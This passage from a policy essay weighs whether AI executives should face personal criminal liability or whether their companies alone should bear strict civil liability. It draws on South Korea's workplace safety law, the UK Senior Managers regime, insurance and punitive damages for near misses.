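The comparison does not prove that the Act failed. The table gives deaths, not deaths per worker, and a slump in construction may have emptied many small, dangerous building sites. Builders were sorted by project value rather than number of workers. Large companies may also have hired contractors for their most dangerous work before and after the law changed. A fire at a battery factory killed 23 people in 2024, enough to distort that year's figures.

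Punishment has also been slow. The National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, reviewed 1,252 cases up to July 2025 and found that about 73% were still under investigation. Judges suspended the sentence in about 86% of convictions. The Service found no clear reduction in deaths attributable to the Act. Executives may have thought a conviction was unlikely to send them to prison, at least until September 2025, when a trial court sentenced the head of the battery company to 15 years.

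None of these figures measures product safety. The best-known prosecution under the civic part of the Act concerns a flooded road tunnel where 14 people died, and the defendants include a mayor. South Korea's experience therefore does not yet show whether threatening chief executives leads to fewer defective goods.

### Who takes the blame?

A law aimed at individuals may punish the wrong ones. Junior staff can end up in what Madeleine Clare Elish called the "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the failures of a system they barely controlled. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where many people blamed the operators even though a misleading indicator light had contributed to their mistakes. After the Boeing crashes, prosecutors charged only one individual, a mid-level pilot, and the jury acquitted him.

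The usual response is to assign responsibility to someone senior before anything goes wrong. Britain does this with written statements of responsibility, and South Korea by placing the duty on the head of the business. Both approaches leave room for evasion. When the UK regime began, some bankers avoided senior posts or played down their importance, according to Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in*. Large South Korean companies appointed chief safety officers, and lawyers have argued since about when this protects the chief executive.

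A named junior officer with no budget would take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The British system guards against this by having regulators examine both the person and the post, which would be difficult in an industry without such a regulator.

### Will people write less down?

If prosecutors have to prove that a manager knew of a danger, the manager faces less legal risk by not knowing. Staff may then give warnings by telephone instead of in writing, or not run safety tests. General Motors employees who took no notes at safety meetings had a similar worry. A commenter on the 2026 LessWrong post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* applies this argument to companies. A developer that could be found negligent for releasing a model after a worrying test has a reason not to look for worrying results.

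The effect depends on how the legislature writes the rule. If managers must take reasonable steps, a manager who keeps no records will struggle to show what they did. A lawyer quoted in IFLR's *The Senior Managers Certification Regime* said that banks' records had improved under the UK regime. For AI developers, a duty to run specified tests and keep the results would work better than a penalty for ignoring bad results, which would give them a reason not to test.

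More documentation does not always make products safer. Some firms in the Prudential Regulation Authority's survey said unclear expectations about documentation had made people more risk-averse. The economist John Kay discussed the complaint that managers who can escape liability by showing they took all reasonable steps will concentrate on ticking boxes. He wondered whether strict liability would be better, with regulators pursuing only the worst cases. That would remove the incentive to compile records as a legal defense, but whether a manager was punished would depend largely on the regulator's discretion.

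### Overcaution, talent and moves abroad

Managers know that courts make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell accept that someone who fears being wrongly found negligent may take excessive care or avoid useful activities. A manager may also bear much of the blame if a new medical model harms a patient, but gets little of the benefit if it saves a thousand.

Half of firms in the British survey reported more risk aversion. The regime was meant to curb reckless banking, but the survey did not cover which risks the firms had stopped taking, so we can't tell from this finding whether the change was good or bad. A developer like the one in the example starts out too careless, so some extra caution would be an improvement. But fear of prosecution might make managers avoid small, visible risks, such as an embarrassing answer from a chatbot, more readily than the risk of a remote catastrophe.

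Employers also worry about recruitment. Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* (2016) reported less interest in senior roles at banks and more defensive behaviour by people already in them. By 2020 most firms said they could fill their posts, though a few thought fewer people wanted to be non-executive directors. The 2025 study of the regime still found concerns about recruitment and retention. These surveys cannot measure how many good candidates, or careless ones, the rules deterred from applying.

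Kay says the lobbyists' worst argument is that talented managers would move abroad, and questions the value of managers who find it too burdensome to answer for their subordinates. This response works better for banks than for AI developers, because a bank needs British approval to serve British customers, while a developer can train a model in one country and offer it in another. Executives would have less reason to leave if the law applied wherever the model was sold, rather than where the company was based.

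Enforcement would still be harder against a person than against a company. A foreign developer may have offices, customers and bank accounts that a court can reach, while its chief executive can stay in their home country, as Takata's executives did. Weil acknowledges in *Your AI Breaks It?* that even a judgment against a company may be hard to collect if the company has few assets in the country where people were hurt, and suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments.

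### Should AI executives be liable, or only their companies?

Some people calling for personal liability have invested in the industry. Tsetis (2026), the author of *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, is an investor in Anthropic and xAI who previously ran a company that sold hair growth supplements. He says the risk of personal liability made him look for dangers that no rule required him to test for, because "personal exposure makes you worry about what isn't on the list". He would punish executives who knowingly release a seriously dangerous system, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems, but not those whose products merely fail.

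His experience illustrates how the threat is supposed to work, but it is one successful founder's recollection. He also overstates the gap in the law when he says that nothing yet holds AI leaders personally accountable. An executive who personally takes part in a negligent release can already be sued, and one who lies to a federal agency can be prosecuted. The law does lack a clear penalty for knowingly taking a grave risk that has not yet hurt anyone.

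In *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) says he would rather rely on state prosecutors and existing laws than on regulators appointed by the Trump administration. The comparison is useful because drunk driving is a crime even if the driver gets home safely. But drivers know the legal limit for alcohol, and a breath test can show whether they exceeded it. AI has no equivalent limit or test, and existing hacking and accomplice laws require an intent that careless executives usually lack.

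Others want to put the liability on companies alone. The LessWrong post proposes treating whatever an AI model does as the act of the company that deploys it, in criminal as well as civil law. If the offence requires intent, the court would ask whether the model had it. The aim is to give full responsibility to the party best able to prevent the harm, so that the company spends its money on safety rather than on proving its innocence. One commenter objected that if a dog bites someone, its owner should pay the medical bills but should not be treated as having bitten the victim.

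Weil, a law professor, prefers strict civil liability for companies that develop the most advanced AI, as already applies to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. In a negligence case, he argues, a court would ask whether the developer followed standard precautions, not whether it should have released such a poorly understood model at all. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) also wants strict liability for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. He would give legal protection to those who build more limited and controllable systems.

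Strict liability does not solve the problem of a company that cannot pay. Shavell's remedies include compulsory insurance. In the example, a fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be $1 billion without the precaution and almost nothing with it, so the developer would buy the precaution. But *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) warns that insurance weakens the incentive to be careful if insurers cannot check whether the precaution is in place. Compulsory insurance also requires insurers willing to cover $100 billion, five times the amount that one proposal for AI insurance treats as feasible.

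Weil would address larger harms by having courts award punitive damages for near misses, where a model does limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. The developer in the example would be unable to pay for $80 billion of the possible harm, which at a 1% chance is an expected $800 million. If near misses were five times as common as disasters, a court could cover that amount by charging $16 billion for each near miss, which the developer could just afford. If they were only twice as common, the charge would have to be $40 billion, which would bankrupt the developer.

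American courts would also have to accept such awards. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of more than nine times the victim's actual losses would rarely be constitutional. A near miss that caused $10 million in damage would therefore normally support at most $90 million in punitive damages, far below the $16 billion that the calculation requires.

A statute could instead require the $500 million precaution and threaten prison for a manager who knowingly skipped it. The penalty would not depend on anyone having $100 billion, and prosecutors could act before a disaster. Weil objects that no regulator yet knows which rules would make the most advanced AI safe. That is a strong reason not to rely on such a statute alone, but some precautions, such as isolating a dangerous model during tests, are already clear enough to write into law.
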